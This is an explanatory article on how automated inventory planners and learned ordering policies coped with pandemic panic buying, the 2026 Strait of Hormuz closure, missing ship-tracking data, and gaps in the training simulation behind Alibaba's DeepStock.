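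A retailer can easily delete the panic-buying peak from its sales data once someone has identified it as a peak. Beal told The Verge that he would probably not use the period to predict the following year, but he expected some new habits to outlast the crisis. A retailer that deleted all its 2020 data would lose evidence of those habits. The panic may also reduce later sales, since a household with six months of toilet paper does not need more. In April 2020, RetailWire asked retailers whether their systems treated panic buying as temporary.

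Walmart later automated part of this cleaning. According to Walmart's *Decking the aisles with data*, the company introduced models for the 2023 holiday season that can "forget" one-time events, such as a once-in-a-lifetime snowstorm in Florida. It published no measurements of how well this works. A freak snowstorm is also an easier case than a pandemic, because the extra demand for goods like snow shovels is clearly temporary.

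### More exceptions than people could check

Retailers commonly let software handle routine orders and ask staff to check the unusual ones. This works as long as unusual orders are few. According to RELEX figures cited by Saarinen and colleagues, 5% of products had a sudden rise in demand in the week when government restrictions began. In a supermarket with 20,000 products, that is 1,000 products. Checking them all once, at one minute each, would take almost 17 hours, and the numbers would change by the next morning.

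The people doing the checking already had heavy workloads. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that one buyer at Tmall, Alibaba's online retail platform, had managed up to thousands of products. Large falls in demand also needed attention. Finland's food service industry, which supplies restaurants and canteens, reported losing 90% of its demand in a day when the government announced closures.

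Human review of a replenishment system is weakest when a shock affects many products at once, which is also when a firm needs it most. The system's errors on different products usually have different causes and appear at different times. In March 2020 they had the same cause and appeared together, so a team large enough for an ordinary week could not review them all.

### Retraining on fresher data

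Instacart's engineers first responded by replacing several weeks of training data with at most ten days' worth, adjusting the settings that control how the model learns, and updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%, still well short of 93%. Sharath Rao, the company's machine learning director, told Vanian that shorter windows give fresher data but less of it.

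The smoothing example shows the same trade-off. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the forecast comes within 10% of the new demand after three weeks instead of nine. It also recovers sooner when the surge ends, although its first forecast after the surge is worse, at 288 instead of 218. In ordinary times, the higher weight makes the forecast less stable. If demand varies at random around a steady average, the variance of the forecast is α/(2 − α) times the variance of demand. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore triples the forecast's variance, from one-ninth to one-third of the variance of demand, and the shop passes the extra swings on to its supplier.

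RetailWire's *When will predictive models become more predictable?* quotes Alex Linden, an analyst at Gartner, as saying that in very volatile times last week's sales are a poor guide to next week's. Several months before the pandemic, Walmart had started giving less weight to the most recent year and more to trends over several years, which a spokesman said helped the company forecast more accurately. Using several years of data makes forecasts less sensitive to a brief panic, but forecasts based on recent data adapt faster to a lasting change. In March 2020, nobody could tell from the sales data which kind of change was happening.

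Instacart later rebuilt its model to avoid choosing a single time window. The new version, which Instacart describes in a follow-up article, combines an item's typical availability over 7 to 180 days, its trend over the past 12 hours to 30 days, and the latest report from a shopper. The model estimates the probability that a shopper will find an item, and the company added adjustable thresholds for how high that probability must be before customers can order it. In a crisis, staff can raise the threshold for one region or category without waiting for the model to learn. A higher threshold disappoints fewer customers but hides some items that are in stock, so someone still has to decide how to balance the two errors.

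### Amazon's essentials rule and other improvised decisions

On March 17, 2020, Amazon stopped accepting new shipments of most goods from the independent sellers who store products in its warehouses. Amazon's *Temporarily prioritizing products coming into our fulfillment centers* (2020) gave priority to household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand products until April 5. Amazon still accepted shipments of other goods that sellers had already created. Amazon took a similar approach with the suppliers it buys from directly.

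A planner could have computed part of this rule. Sales and stock records show which products are running out, and an optimizer can calculate which deliveries make the best use of limited space and labor. But putting medical supplies ahead of a more profitable product was an improvisation by the test used here, because it meant changing the goal and the planner had no measure of how badly a household needed either one.

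The rule was blunt, and sellers bore much of its cost. One seller replied that goods were already at sea. Another had sent a large shipment the day before and would have sent much more with some warning. A third predicted that sellers would go bankrupt. A planner that counted only Amazon's costs would have ignored these losses, and the notice does not show how Amazon weighed them.

Amazon later built a similar ranking into its software. Amazon Science's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic* explains that the inventory system can now prioritize goods that customers need quickly, such as baby food, over those that can wait, such as a camera lens. Before the pandemic, a separate tool for rationing warehouse capacity ran in perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year, around events such as Black Friday. During the pandemic, it ran all year in about a dozen countries.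 The forecasting team also deployed a model that picks out the past periods most relevant to the one ahead. This model should help most when something similar has happened before.

Grocers in Finland also improvised. According to Saarinen and colleagues, they replaced automatic replenishment with manual planning for the most affected products and wrote new rules about which categories to deliver first. The bottleneck had moved from stock to warehouse and truck capacity, so grocers could no longer fill every store's order. Bakeries stopped waiting for orders of the scarcest products and divided what they could make among retailers according to past demand. The retailers still used their planning systems to help carry out the priorities that people had chosen.

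Shops in many countries also limited how many packs of toilet paper or flour each customer could buy. A replenishment planner takes demand as given and chooses an order, so it cannot choose to set a purchase limit. That option is fairly easy to add to the software once somebody has thought of it.

Saarinen and colleagues credit these changes with keeping shortages brief, and retailers told them that forecasting had not been important in managing the shock. Their evidence comes from interviews with companies about their own performance, with no comparison group that kept its automatic systems running. By contrast, Alicia Boler Davis, who ran Amazon's warehouses, said in Northwestern Engineering's *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic* (2021) that she could not imagine having managed without machine learning, which gave the company different scenarios to plan for. The two accounts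 are compatible. Finnish firms also used scenarios, and it is useful to work out what a firm would need if demand doubled even when nobody can forecast whether it will.

### Alibaba's model of partly filled orders

Alibaba made the shortage an input to its replenishment planner. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, whose orders human buyers could not change. It combined reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, with a game-theoretic method for predicting how suppliers would respond. The network learned how the size of an order affected its lead time and its fill rate, the share of the ordered goods that the supplier delivers.

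Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth, as an illustration, that ordering twice the normal amount during a lockdown might increase lead time by 30% and reduce the fill rate by 20%. If a normal order of 100 units would arrive complete in ten days, an order for 200 would bring 160 units after thirteen days. A shop that has 100 units left and sells 10 a day would run out on day ten, have nothing to sell for three days, and then receive more than it needs.

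This would explain an odd result from the trial at Tmall, which ran from August 2020 to November 2021. Human buyers placed larger orders during lockdowns, yet their products sold out more often. The algorithms had fewer stockouts than the buyers and held less inventory. The researchers estimated that, for goods with $10 million in daily sales, an algorithm would improve annual results by $19 million if it did not fully model the supplier's response and by $31 million if it did.

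Learning how suppliers behave can lead a planner to order more rather than less. If a supplier ships half of every order and large orders take no longer, a single buyer's best response is to order twice as much. Lee and colleagues identified this defensive over-ordering as a cause of the bullwhip effect, and a neural network could learn it as easily as a person could. Alibaba's result depends on large orders taking longer to arrive.

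The comparison with human buyers also has limits. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. Chicago Booth describes the algorithms as best suited to slow-moving products, and Xin gives toilet paper as an example of a fast-moving product better left to people. Xie and colleagues add that this version of the system needed separate models for different groups of products; Alibaba has since replaced it.

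Researchers began the first trial at a Shanghai supermarket in April 2020, after China's first lockdowns. Chinese cities then locked down intermittently for two years, so the algorithms had repeated examples to learn from. The trial is good evidence that a planner can learn to handle a recurring disruption, but it cannot show how the same planner would have performed in January 2020. Xin also noted that suppliers share inside information that the model cannot capture. If a supplier phones to say that its factory will close on Friday, a human buyer can act that day, but the closure will not affect the order history until deliveries fail to arrive.

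## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 the problem was which routes ships could use, whereas in the pandemic planners had mostly been wrong about what people would buy. The Strait of Hormuz, 34 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. In 2024 it carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and 84% of the crude went to Asia. In the last week before the war, according to the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD, 2026), the strait carried 38% of the world's seaborne trade in crude oil, 29% in liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), 19% in liquefied natural gas (LNG), 13% in chemicals, including fertilizers, and 3% in containers.

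### A route that kept closing

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guard was warning ships by radio that they could not pass. Crossings had averaged 141 a day that month. They fell to 81 on the first day of the war, 20 on the second and 10 on the third, according to Mexico Business News' *UNCTAD Warns Hormuz Crisis Threatens Global Trade*. By March 6, crossings were down 97%. A planning agent that updated its lead times once a week could still have been using prewar figures by then.

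Higher insurance premiums and the withdrawal of cover helped close the strait. Just before the strikes, the premium for a single passage rose from 0.125% of a ship's insured value to between 0.2% and 0.4%, or from $125,000 to as much as $400,000 for a $100 million tanker. Within days of the first attacks, insurers were withdrawing cover altogether. The strait remained legally open, and a planning agent using only distances and sailing times would have detected no change.

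The two sides then announced a reopening more than once. After a ceasefire on April 8, Iran let commercial ships through on April 17 and reimposed restrictions a day later. On June 17, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, but Iran declared the strait closed again on June 20, and the truce collapsed on July 8. A planner programmed to treat a signed agreement as the end of the disruption would have twice sent cargo back toward the strait too early.

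By the autumn, Gulf oil exports were recovering much faster than shipping in general. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that Gulf producers exported 18.4 million barrels a day in October, 26% below the pre-war level. Crude exports were back to 82% of their pre-war volume, but exports of refined products and LPG were still at about half. European diesel cost almost $180 a barrel, 77% more than before the war. The IEA had forecast a global oil deficit for the fourth quarter but now expected a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day, so even specialists with good data had trouble forecasting a few months ahead.

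Other goods had no easy alternative route. LNG exports through the strait were down 95% and fertilizer exports had fallen sharply, according to early trade data reported in August in UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). gCaptain's *Iran Blacklists 46 Ships On Hormuz 'Non-Compliant' List* cites an UNCTAD estimate that about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer, some 16 million tonnes a year, normally passes through the strait. gCaptain also put the early surge in container ship diversions at 360%.

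The strait was still dangerous by December. gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reported on November 26 that freight and insurance costs were close to their wartime highs. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) cited a count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November, 18 of them involving crude oil tankers.

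### The pipelines, and the loss of one of them

Two pipelines allow oil to leave the region without passing through the strait. Saudi Arabia's East-West line runs to Yanbu on the Red Sea, and a line in the United Arab Emirates ends on the coast outside the strait. In *A critical pipeline that helped cushion the Hormuz shock just shut*, Tai and two colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey (2026) estimate that together the lines carried about 5 million barrels a day more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, an increase equal to a quarter of what the strait used to carry. The two states and their oil companies controlled the decision to send more oil through the lines, and they could act within weeks because the pipes already existed. Most of the cost had come earlier, in building and maintaining capacity that looked underused in normal years.

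A planner with pre-2026 data could have proposed this. The pipelines and their capacities were public knowledge, so someone only had to set the strait's capacity to zero and rerun the calculation.

The same planner would probably have trusted the result too much. In September drones attacked the East-West pipeline, and the Saudi energy ministry shut it as a precaution. The shutdown probably began on September 11, when The National's *Saudi Arabia closes East-West oil pipeline following attacks* (2026) reported it, although a Reuters story in Al-Monitor, *Saudi Arabia restarts East-West oil pipeline, to resume exports from Yanbu* (2026), dates it to September 13. Enerdata's *Saudi Arabia shuts down 7 mb/d East-West crude pipeline after drone attacks* (2026) gives the line's capacity as 7 million barrels a day. MEED's *Saudi Arabia shuts East-West oil pipeline after drone strikes* (2026) put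 the loss to the world market at about 4 million barrels a day. By September 22 the line was pumping again at a low rate. Losing 4 million barrels a day for ten days comes to about 40 million barrels.

The strait was not a workable alternative in the meantime. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, counted a dozen commodity vessels on the weekend of September 19, down from 35 a week earlier. Oil that did reach Yanbu still had to leave through the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were increasing their control over shipping, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi shuts down East-West pipeline* (2026).

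Planners often get this kind of risk wrong because they treat routes as independent. Suppose a planner gives the strait and the pipeline each a 5% chance of being unusable in any week. If the two are independent, both fail in 0.25% of weeks, or about once in eight years. But a country at war that wants to stop its neighbors' exports has a reason to attack the pipeline because the strait is closed. The chance of losing both could then be close to 5%, or once in 20 weeks. Planners can't learn this from data on calm years, when neither route fails. A person who had read about the war could have worked it out, and a language-model agent might have too if someone had asked it how the pipeline could fail.

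### Stocks, new suppliers and escorted tankers

On March 11, eleven days into the war, the IEA's 32 member countries agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the largest release ever. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Middle East war triggers the largest supply disruption in history* reports that the vote was unanimous. The total equals only 20 days of the strait's normal traffic, and countries could not release it all at once. Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* reports that about 164 million barrels had reached the market by mid-May. That is roughly 2.6 million barrels a day, around half of what the pipelines added.

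The release left member countries with smaller emergency reserves for the next shock. Their governments had held 1.25 billion barrels for emergencies, according to the March edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), so they had committed about a third of that in one decision. The August edition found that all observed oil stocks worldwide, public and private, had fallen by 410 million barrels since the war began. Member countries have since planned to offer another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, including 15 million of diesel.

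Software could easily have calculated how long the reserves would last at different rates of release, but it could not have made 32 governments agree or decided how much to keep back in case the war went on. A company's planning agent cannot order such a release. The release changed the price and availability of oil overnight for refineries and airlines, and an agent that used only its company's order history would have detected the change late.

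Meanwhile, refiners changed the crude they bought and the products they made, and producers elsewhere, including the United States, exported more. Tai estimates that more than one in five barrels of seaborne oil moved differently in the second quarter than before the disruption. These changes came from thousands of separate commercial decisions, so no single party directed them or recorded their total cost. The disruption also contributed to a drop in refining. In July, the world's refineries processed almost 5 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, partly because of attacks on Russian refineries.

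Optimizers are well suited to this kind of substitution. One complex owned by Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, can process over 200 grades of crude, and software can compare them in seconds if it has current prices and details of which contracts allow a switch. The weak point is the assumption that the replacement crude will still be available. Most buyers of oil shipped through the strait were in Asia and lost their supplies in the same week, so many of them would have been looking for similar crude. A planning agent that treats the market price as fixed will recommend a purchase that is no longer available by the time a buyer tries to make it.

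By November, shipowners were increasingly converting tankers built for refined products to carry crude, which may leave fewer ships for diesel, the fuel in shortest supply. A fleet planner normally treats each ship's type as fixed, so it would not have suggested conversion unless somebody had added that option.

Of the responses to the closure, the escorted night crossing is the hardest to imagine an AI planner proposing. FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran* (2026), a repost of a CNN report, follows the supertanker Kiku, which an Iranian drone had hit in June. In late July, the ship loaded crude in Qatar. On July 31, off Dubai, it switched off the transponder that broadcasts its position and vanished from tracking services. State oil companies from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates were sending tankers through the strait at night under US military escort.

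Crossing at night with a naval escort and the transponder off took about five months to become a regular tactic. An earlier American escort mission had started on May 4 and stopped two days later. The crossings were expensive and dangerous. Freight rates from the Middle East to Asia were still near record levels in November, and Schuler reports that most of the known projectile strikes since July 6 had been on the southern route, off Oman, which a growing number of ships were using. No planner with pre-2026 data had this tactic among its actions, and no firm could have carried it out without a government's help. It was improvisation by the test used for the earlier disruptions.

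### Ship positions that are missing or false

The escorted crossings kept oil moving, but they also damaged the data that planners rely on. Large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity, speed, course and position by radio. Tracking companies collect and sell these signals, and supply chain software uses them to estimate arrival times and typical voyage durations, and to assess whether a route is open.

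On Monday, August 24, the tracking company Kpler detected only two commodity vessels crossing the strait, both entering the Gulf. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026) also reports a provisional estimate from Vortexa, a rival tracker, that 5 million barrels of oil passed through that day. A planning agent that counted only visible ships would have concluded that no commodities were leaving the Gulf.

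The gap between visible crossings and reported oil flows persisted in December. EconoTimes reported on December 3 that visible crossings were at 6% of a pre-war average of about 138 a day, or roughly eight ships. The day before, it had put oil flows at 10 to 12 million barrels a day. If four of the eight ships were leaving the Gulf, they would have carried only 8 million barrels even if all four were full supertankers with 2 million each, which is very unlikely. Much of the oil must have been on ships that did not appear in tracking data.

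A single buyer has to decide what to do when the signal from a tanker carrying its cargo disappears. Suppose a refinery uses 100,000 barrels of crude a day and has 1.5 million in its tanks. A tanker carrying 2 million more is due in 12 days, but its signal disappears today. A replacement would take 20 days to arrive, and the refinery normally orders its next cargo only when the previous one comes in.

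| How the planner counts the silent cargo | If the ship is crossing safely | If Iran has seized it |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule until it is overdue | Correct | Orders a replacement on day 12; the refinery has no crude for 17 days |
| Lost at once | A second cargo arrives on day 20 and lifts stock to 3.5 million barrels, against a usual peak of 2.3 million | Orders a replacement today; the refinery has no crude for 5 days |

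The arithmetic behind each row is correct, but the first row repeats the error of the shop that kept lost goods on its books, and the second is the opposite error. If many refineries made the second error at once, they would order extra cargoes just when tankers were scarcest, and suppliers would mistake those orders for a real surge in demand.

The better row depends on how likely a seizure or an attack is, and the missing signals distort that estimate too. Schuler gives figures from UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that collects reports of attacks. Its November 13 assessment counted five security incidents in the strait and 308 crossings in a week, including crossings by ships without signals. That is about one incident for every 62 crossings. A planner that saw only eight ships a day would divide the same five incidents by about 56 crossings and get one in 11. The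 comparison is rough because the two traffic counts are three weeks apart, but the direction of the error is clear, since attacks are widely reported and safe crossings without signals may go unrecorded. The planner would overestimate the risk more than fivefold and might abandon a route that was still worth using.

The ships that broadcast their position are also an unrepresentative sample. UKMTO noted that most of them used the route near Iran. A planner that learned sailing times and risks from those ships would apply those estimates to cargoes that take the other route.

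Vortexa warns that it may revise its counts as more information arrives. A developer would normally train a planner on the revised figures for last year's traffic, but the planner has to act on today's preliminary ones. It will therefore also tend to detect a drop in traffic every day, even when traffic is steady.

False ship positions can do more harm than missing ones. Software can flag the gap left by a missing signal, but a false position can look like normal progress, so the planner calculates a wrong arrival date from it without warning anyone. This can happen when someone jams or fakes the satellite signals a ship uses to find its location, or when a crew broadcasts a false position. In *Ghost Ships Are Hurting Supply Chain Visibility*, Chandran (2026) warned manufacturers in July that the problem was worst around Hormuz.

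If a ship doesn't send its position, improving the planner's logic won't recover it. The planner needs a second source, such as a satellite image, the loading port's records or a call to the shipowner, and that source may also be unreliable. For example, UKMTO's fuller count of crossings relies on American reports of escorted ships, which UKMTO said it could not verify. The United States is a party to the war and has an interest in showing that the strait is passable. A planner can at least record when a ship's position was last confirmed, alongside its latest reported position, and stop treating confirmed and reported positions as equally reliable.

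### Whether AI limited the damage

Some people credit AI with softening the shock. The most developed version of this argument is *The Cathedral, The Bazaar And The Hormuz Catastrophe That Never Came*, a June 14 opinion piece by Konrad (2026), a ship's captain. Konrad points out that experts had predicted oil at $200 a barrel and widespread famine. Three months later, American shops were full and Brent crude had fallen by a fifth from its peak. He suggests that the efficiency AI companies had long promised may finally have arrived, and that the proof is that the predicted disaster didn't happen. He presents this as a possibility he "cannot shake", which is more modest than his headline.

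The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that AI helped avert one, because other causes are well documented. The pipelines and the emergency stocks together supplied more than 7 million barrels a day in the spring, other producers exported more, and people used less oil. Full shelves in the United States are also a poor test because, as Konrad himself notes, the country imports very little oil through the strait and is a leading energy exporter. In Vietnam, by contrast, drivers were already facing shortages and panic buying on March 10.

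Konrad's argument is also hard to test against prices. He writes that the savings from AI never reached consumers because the war absorbed them. On that view, falling prices would be evidence for AI, but high prices wouldn't count against it, because something else could have used up its benefits. It was too early to say that the damage had been capped. North Sea Dated, a price for physical crude cargoes, peaked at $136 in October, above the level of just over $120 that Konrad had given for Brent in the spring.

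For AI to explain the mild outcome by June, the shipping industry would also have had to adopt it widely and use it well within about three months. Konrad, however, describes shipping as an industry that adopts nothing until something breaks, and says it met the promises about AI with a shrug.

A trade survey by HFS Research makes it unlikely that autonomous agents were rerouting much of the world's oil, because almost none of the leaders surveyed could name a fully autonomous operation in their own firms. But HFS asked about firms in general, not about their response to the closure, and its question left out software that advises a person who then decides. The survey would therefore have missed a trader who asked a language model in March for a list of alternative suppliers.

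Governments made the biggest decisions. The IEA's member governments released the stocks, the Saudi and Emirati authorities controlled the pipelines, and the US military escorted the tankers. AI may have helped with smaller commercial decisions, such as which crude to buy or which ship to charter, for which optimization software was already well suited. Measuring that help would require records from refiners or shipping companies of what their software recommended, what people did instead, and how similar firms without the software fared, and neither full shelves nor a survey of executives would be an adequate substitute.

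## Alibaba's learned ordering policy and the limits of its training model

Alibaba has published comparisons of roughly this kind for DeepStock, the software that orders its own stock, though they come from calmer times. DeepStock replaced the planner that Alibaba had trained during the pandemic's supply shortages, and by October 2025 it was ordering every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall. Xie and colleagues, three of whom work for Alibaba, count more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse pairs.

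### How replaying old sales trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the planner, which researchers call a policy, makes decisions in a simulation. The simulation scores them, and the training software adjusts the neural network to improve the score. Alibaba's simulation replays real sales histories, each covering 90 days for one product:

1. Every few days, typically four or seven, the policy receives the product's current data and chooses an order.
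2. The goods arrive exactly one lead time later, typically five or seven days.
3. Each day, customers ask for as many units as they did on that day in the past, and the simulation sells them whatever is in stock.
4. The simulation records whether the product sold out and how much was left.

The score combines two measures. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with nothing in stock. The turnover time is the average leftover stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit waits in the warehouse. One percentage point of stockout rate counts about as much as two days of turnover time. Because an order affects the score only days later, Alibaba's training method (deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG) also trains a second network to estimate an order's later effect on the score.

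Replay works because customers' demand does not depend on what the policy orders, so one history is enough to test any number of policies. But how a supplier performs depends on the order, and the records show only how it handled the order Alibaba actually placed, not how it would have handled one three times as large. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that every order arrives in full and on time.

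The policy's inputs include the stock on hand and the quantity due to arrive on each coming day. Another 190 inputs describe the product and its market, including its category, supplier, lead time, profit margin, upcoming promotions, and past and forecast demand. One network now handles all the products, which saves a lot of work but means that a flaw in it can affect the whole catalog at once.

### Two formulas that discourage blunders

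A network that outputs order quantities directly can make elementary mistakes, especially when its training settings are poorly tuned. Xie and colleagues made these less likely by changing what the network's output means. In the inventory formula, the output is a target:

order = max(target − total inventory, 0)

Total inventory is the stock on hand plus everything on order. The policy follows the order-up-to rule, with a target that the network recalculates each time. This discourages large orders for a product that already has plenty of stock.

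In the demand formula, the network outputs five weights, w₁ to w₅:

order = w₁ × recent demand + w₂ × longer-term past demand + w₃ × near-term forecast + w₄ × longer-term forecast + w₅

Demand figures set the scale of each order, which discourages small orders for products that sell in large quantities. This also lets one network handle both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.

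DeepStock combines the two by using the weighted sum as the target:

order = max(weighted sum of demand figures − total inventory, 0)

Suppose the four demand figures are 10, 8, 12 and 9 units a day and the network outputs weights of 2, 1, 3, 1 and 5. The target is 20 + 8 + 36 + 9 + 5 = 78 units. The policy orders 18 units if 60 are already in stock or on order, and none if 90 are.

Xie and colleagues describe both formulas as a bias toward sensible behavior and acknowledge that the network can in principle undo them. The network also uses the inventory figures to calculate its weights, so it could, for example, learn to raise the target by one unit for every unit in stock, which would cancel the subtraction.

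### Results against different baselines

Alibaba trained several versions of the policy on 50,000 sales histories from July to September 2024 and tested them on 5,000 from February to April 2025. The table compares them with the version that uses DDPG and both formulas. Positive numbers are worse.

| Version | Stockout rate (percentage points) | Turnover time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no formula | +10.10 | +6.13 |
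| DDPG, inventory formula only | +6.03 | +6.46 |
| DDPG, demand formula only | +4.41 | −0.41 |
| Differentiable simulator, inventory formula only | +2.18 | −2.81 |

The differentiable simulator, a training method that Amazon has used, calculates how a small change to the network would have changed the total cost of a replayed history. Its best version, shown in the table, had more stockouts but held less stock than the DDPG version with both formulas. At Alibaba's exchange rate of two days per percentage point, it is about a day and a half worse overall.

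These baselines are also neural networks, so the test doesn't show whether DeepStock beats a person or a fixed rule. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, and each round took about a day for DDPG. The formulas help most when tuning is limited, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

The field results have more useful baselines, but each has a weakness. In July 2024, Alibaba piloted the policy on 10% of its imported products and compared the change in their results with the change for the other 90%. The pilot products' stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time by 9.53 days relative to the other products. However, Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, and some of them would probably have improved without the policy.

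In April 2025, the policy took over ordering for all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Alibaba then simulated what its old software would have done that month, using the order dates and lead times that actually occurred. Compared with the simulation, the policy's turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. The biggest gain, about four days, was for the fastest-selling domestic products, and the smallest, about 0.6 days, was for the slowest-selling ones. Alibaba estimated that it needed 350 million yuan less inventory, which would save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

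In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than a year earlier. Xie and colleagues note that this comparison does not control for other changes between the two years.

### What the simulation leaves out

No order in the simulation is ever late, incomplete or lost. Xie and colleagues write that after an unexpected shipping delay "the policy would proceed all the same", and that it may keep too little stock if lead times are highly random. They argue that a simpler simulation improves training enough to outweigh the loss of realism. The April results support this argument for ordinary variation, since real lead times varied that month.

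A long delay is a harder case. Suppose a product has a target of 130 units, with 30 on the shelf and 100 due tomorrow. The policy correctly orders nothing. But if the 100 units are stuck at a closed port and the records still list them as due tomorrow, the policy will replace the 30 units as they sell but never the 100. This is the same silent failure as in the shop that lost goods in a truck fire.

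A person who checked the product on two consecutive days might notice that the delivery was due "tomorrow" both times. DeepStock's policy cannot make that comparison because it calculates each order from the current data alone. Its inventory data also has an entry for each coming day but none for overdue goods, because goods are never overdue in the simulation. Engineers could add an input for lateness, but the network would not learn to use it if its value were always zero during training.

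Unlike Alibaba's pandemic-era planner, DeepStock trains in a simulation where every delivery is complete, so it also doesn't learn to allow for suppliers that ship only part of an order.

The demand data has limits too. Alibaba estimates missed sales from the time of day when a product ran out. This method doesn't work when the product is already out of stock at the start of the day, so a long stockout could make demand look low and reduce the target.

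Alibaba aims to retrain the policy about every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. The policy can react to a surge immediately, because recent demand is one of its inputs, but it learned how to react from a period that may have included nothing similar. Data from the surge then stays in the training set for up to 90 days, and the last policy trained on it may run for another 45 days.

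Good average results are weak evidence about any of this. If 1,000 of a million product-warehouse pairs stood empty for a whole month, the average stockout rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. Comparing the policy with the old software might not reveal the problem either, because if both count a lost shipment as stock, both fail in the same way and the comparison shows no difference. Xie and colleagues chose July and August for the year-on-year comparison because those months have no major promotions, which makes the comparison fairer but a poor test of how the policy handles a shock.

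Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that the method's successes depend on accurate simulators. He also warns that training can settle on a poor policy without any sign of this.

### Orders in rarely visited states

A policy can also go wrong when its records are accurate. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) checked whether trained policies follow rules that mathematicians have proved for the best possible policy. One rule is that a new order should shrink as stock on hand or already on order grows, but by no more than one unit for each extra unit of stock.

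The policies performed well on average. With a lead time of seven periods, they earned 5.7% more than a standard order-up-to rule, even though the rule used the true distribution of demand and the policies had only past sales data. Yet for some combinations of stock and incoming deliveries, they placed larger orders when inventory was higher.

The cause was the narrow range of situations, or states, that came up in training. A policy that manages stock well keeps it within a narrow band, so training rarely corrects the orders the policy would place outside that band. Those bad orders do almost no harm until a shock pushes stock out of the band.

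The researchers' remedy is a penalty during training:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × sum of max(0, violation)²

Each violation measures how far the policy breaks one of the rules, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the violations penalizes large ones much more heavily than small ones. The training software applies the penalty only in the states the policy visits, so nothing guarantees that the policy will follow the rules in other states, though Maggiar and colleagues hope that the good behavior will carry over.

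To test this, they used real weekly sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They trained policies on 2013 data that included no Christmas and tested them on data from 2014 onward, which included several Christmases and the April 2016 earthquake. For each of five training sizes, they drew 200 sets of products and trained two policies on each set, one with the penalty and one without.

With 1,000 products in each set, the median reward was 2,198 without the penalty and 2,200 with it. The average without the penalty was about −735,000 because a few of the 200 policies, perhaps only one, did disastrously. In one example, the demand spike after the earthquake set off a loop of ever-larger purchases. One product's stock normally stayed below about 300 units. Above that level, the unpenalized policy's orders were essentially noise, so high stock could trigger another purchase and push stock even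 higher.

The exact benefit of the penalty is uncertain because the published averages for the penalized policies appear to contain a copying error, with several matching the medians for the unpenalized policies to the last digit. The distribution of results still shows fewer disasters with the penalty. More data also helped. With 10,000 products, the unpenalized average was 2,232, close to the median of 2,240. Alibaba trains on 50,000 histories, so DeepStock may be less prone to this failure.

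### When structure helps and when it hides errors

The earthquake test suggests that structure can help outside the training data. Demand was far beyond anything in training, but the stock records were accurate and deliveries arrived as expected, so it was still right to buy less when stock was high. The failure the penalty prevented was also easy to spot, and a simple limit on total stock would have stopped it.

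The same rule makes things worse when a shipment is lost. A policy that follows it will order less because it counts goods that will not arrive, and DeepStock's inventory formula subtracts those goods one for one. The resulting order is modest and easy to explain, so in this case the structure makes an error look reasonable. The structure prevents wild orders that people would catch, but it doesn't prevent a plausible order based on a false record.

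Maggiar and colleagues advise against building a complete order-up-to rule into a network, because a small change in how the supply system works could make the rule obsolete. DeepStock's formula is close to such a rule, although the network can learn to override it.

Evidence from revenue management, where firms decide what to offer customers and at what price, is mixed. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) built a model of customer choice into reinforcement learning, then changed the level of demand or competition after training. The choice model improved results in five of ten scenarios, by up to 12.4%, and worsened them in two, by up to 9.6%. The test conditions favored this approach because customers still chose in the way the model assumed.

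### Tests on disruptions absent from training

Several recent studies test learned inventory policies under changing conditions, but they leave out the most important case. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) measures each policy's profit as a percentage of what a planner with perfect foresight would earn. A network trained to copy expert decisions earned 95% when demand was steady but 33% when it changed. A fixed reorder rule fell from 86% to 51%. A network trained on widely varied demand earned 74% when demand was steady and 77% when it changed, but it also received the current demand settings, which the other two had to estimate. When the fixed rule was given the same settings, it averaged 71% across all the main scenarios, compared with 75% for that network.

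Barati and Hu leave supply disruptions and random lead times to future work. Their simulation also counts goods as in transit only if the supplier shipped them, to avoid what they call "phantom inventory". That is sensible for comparing policies, but it means the lost-shipment error can't occur in the simulation.

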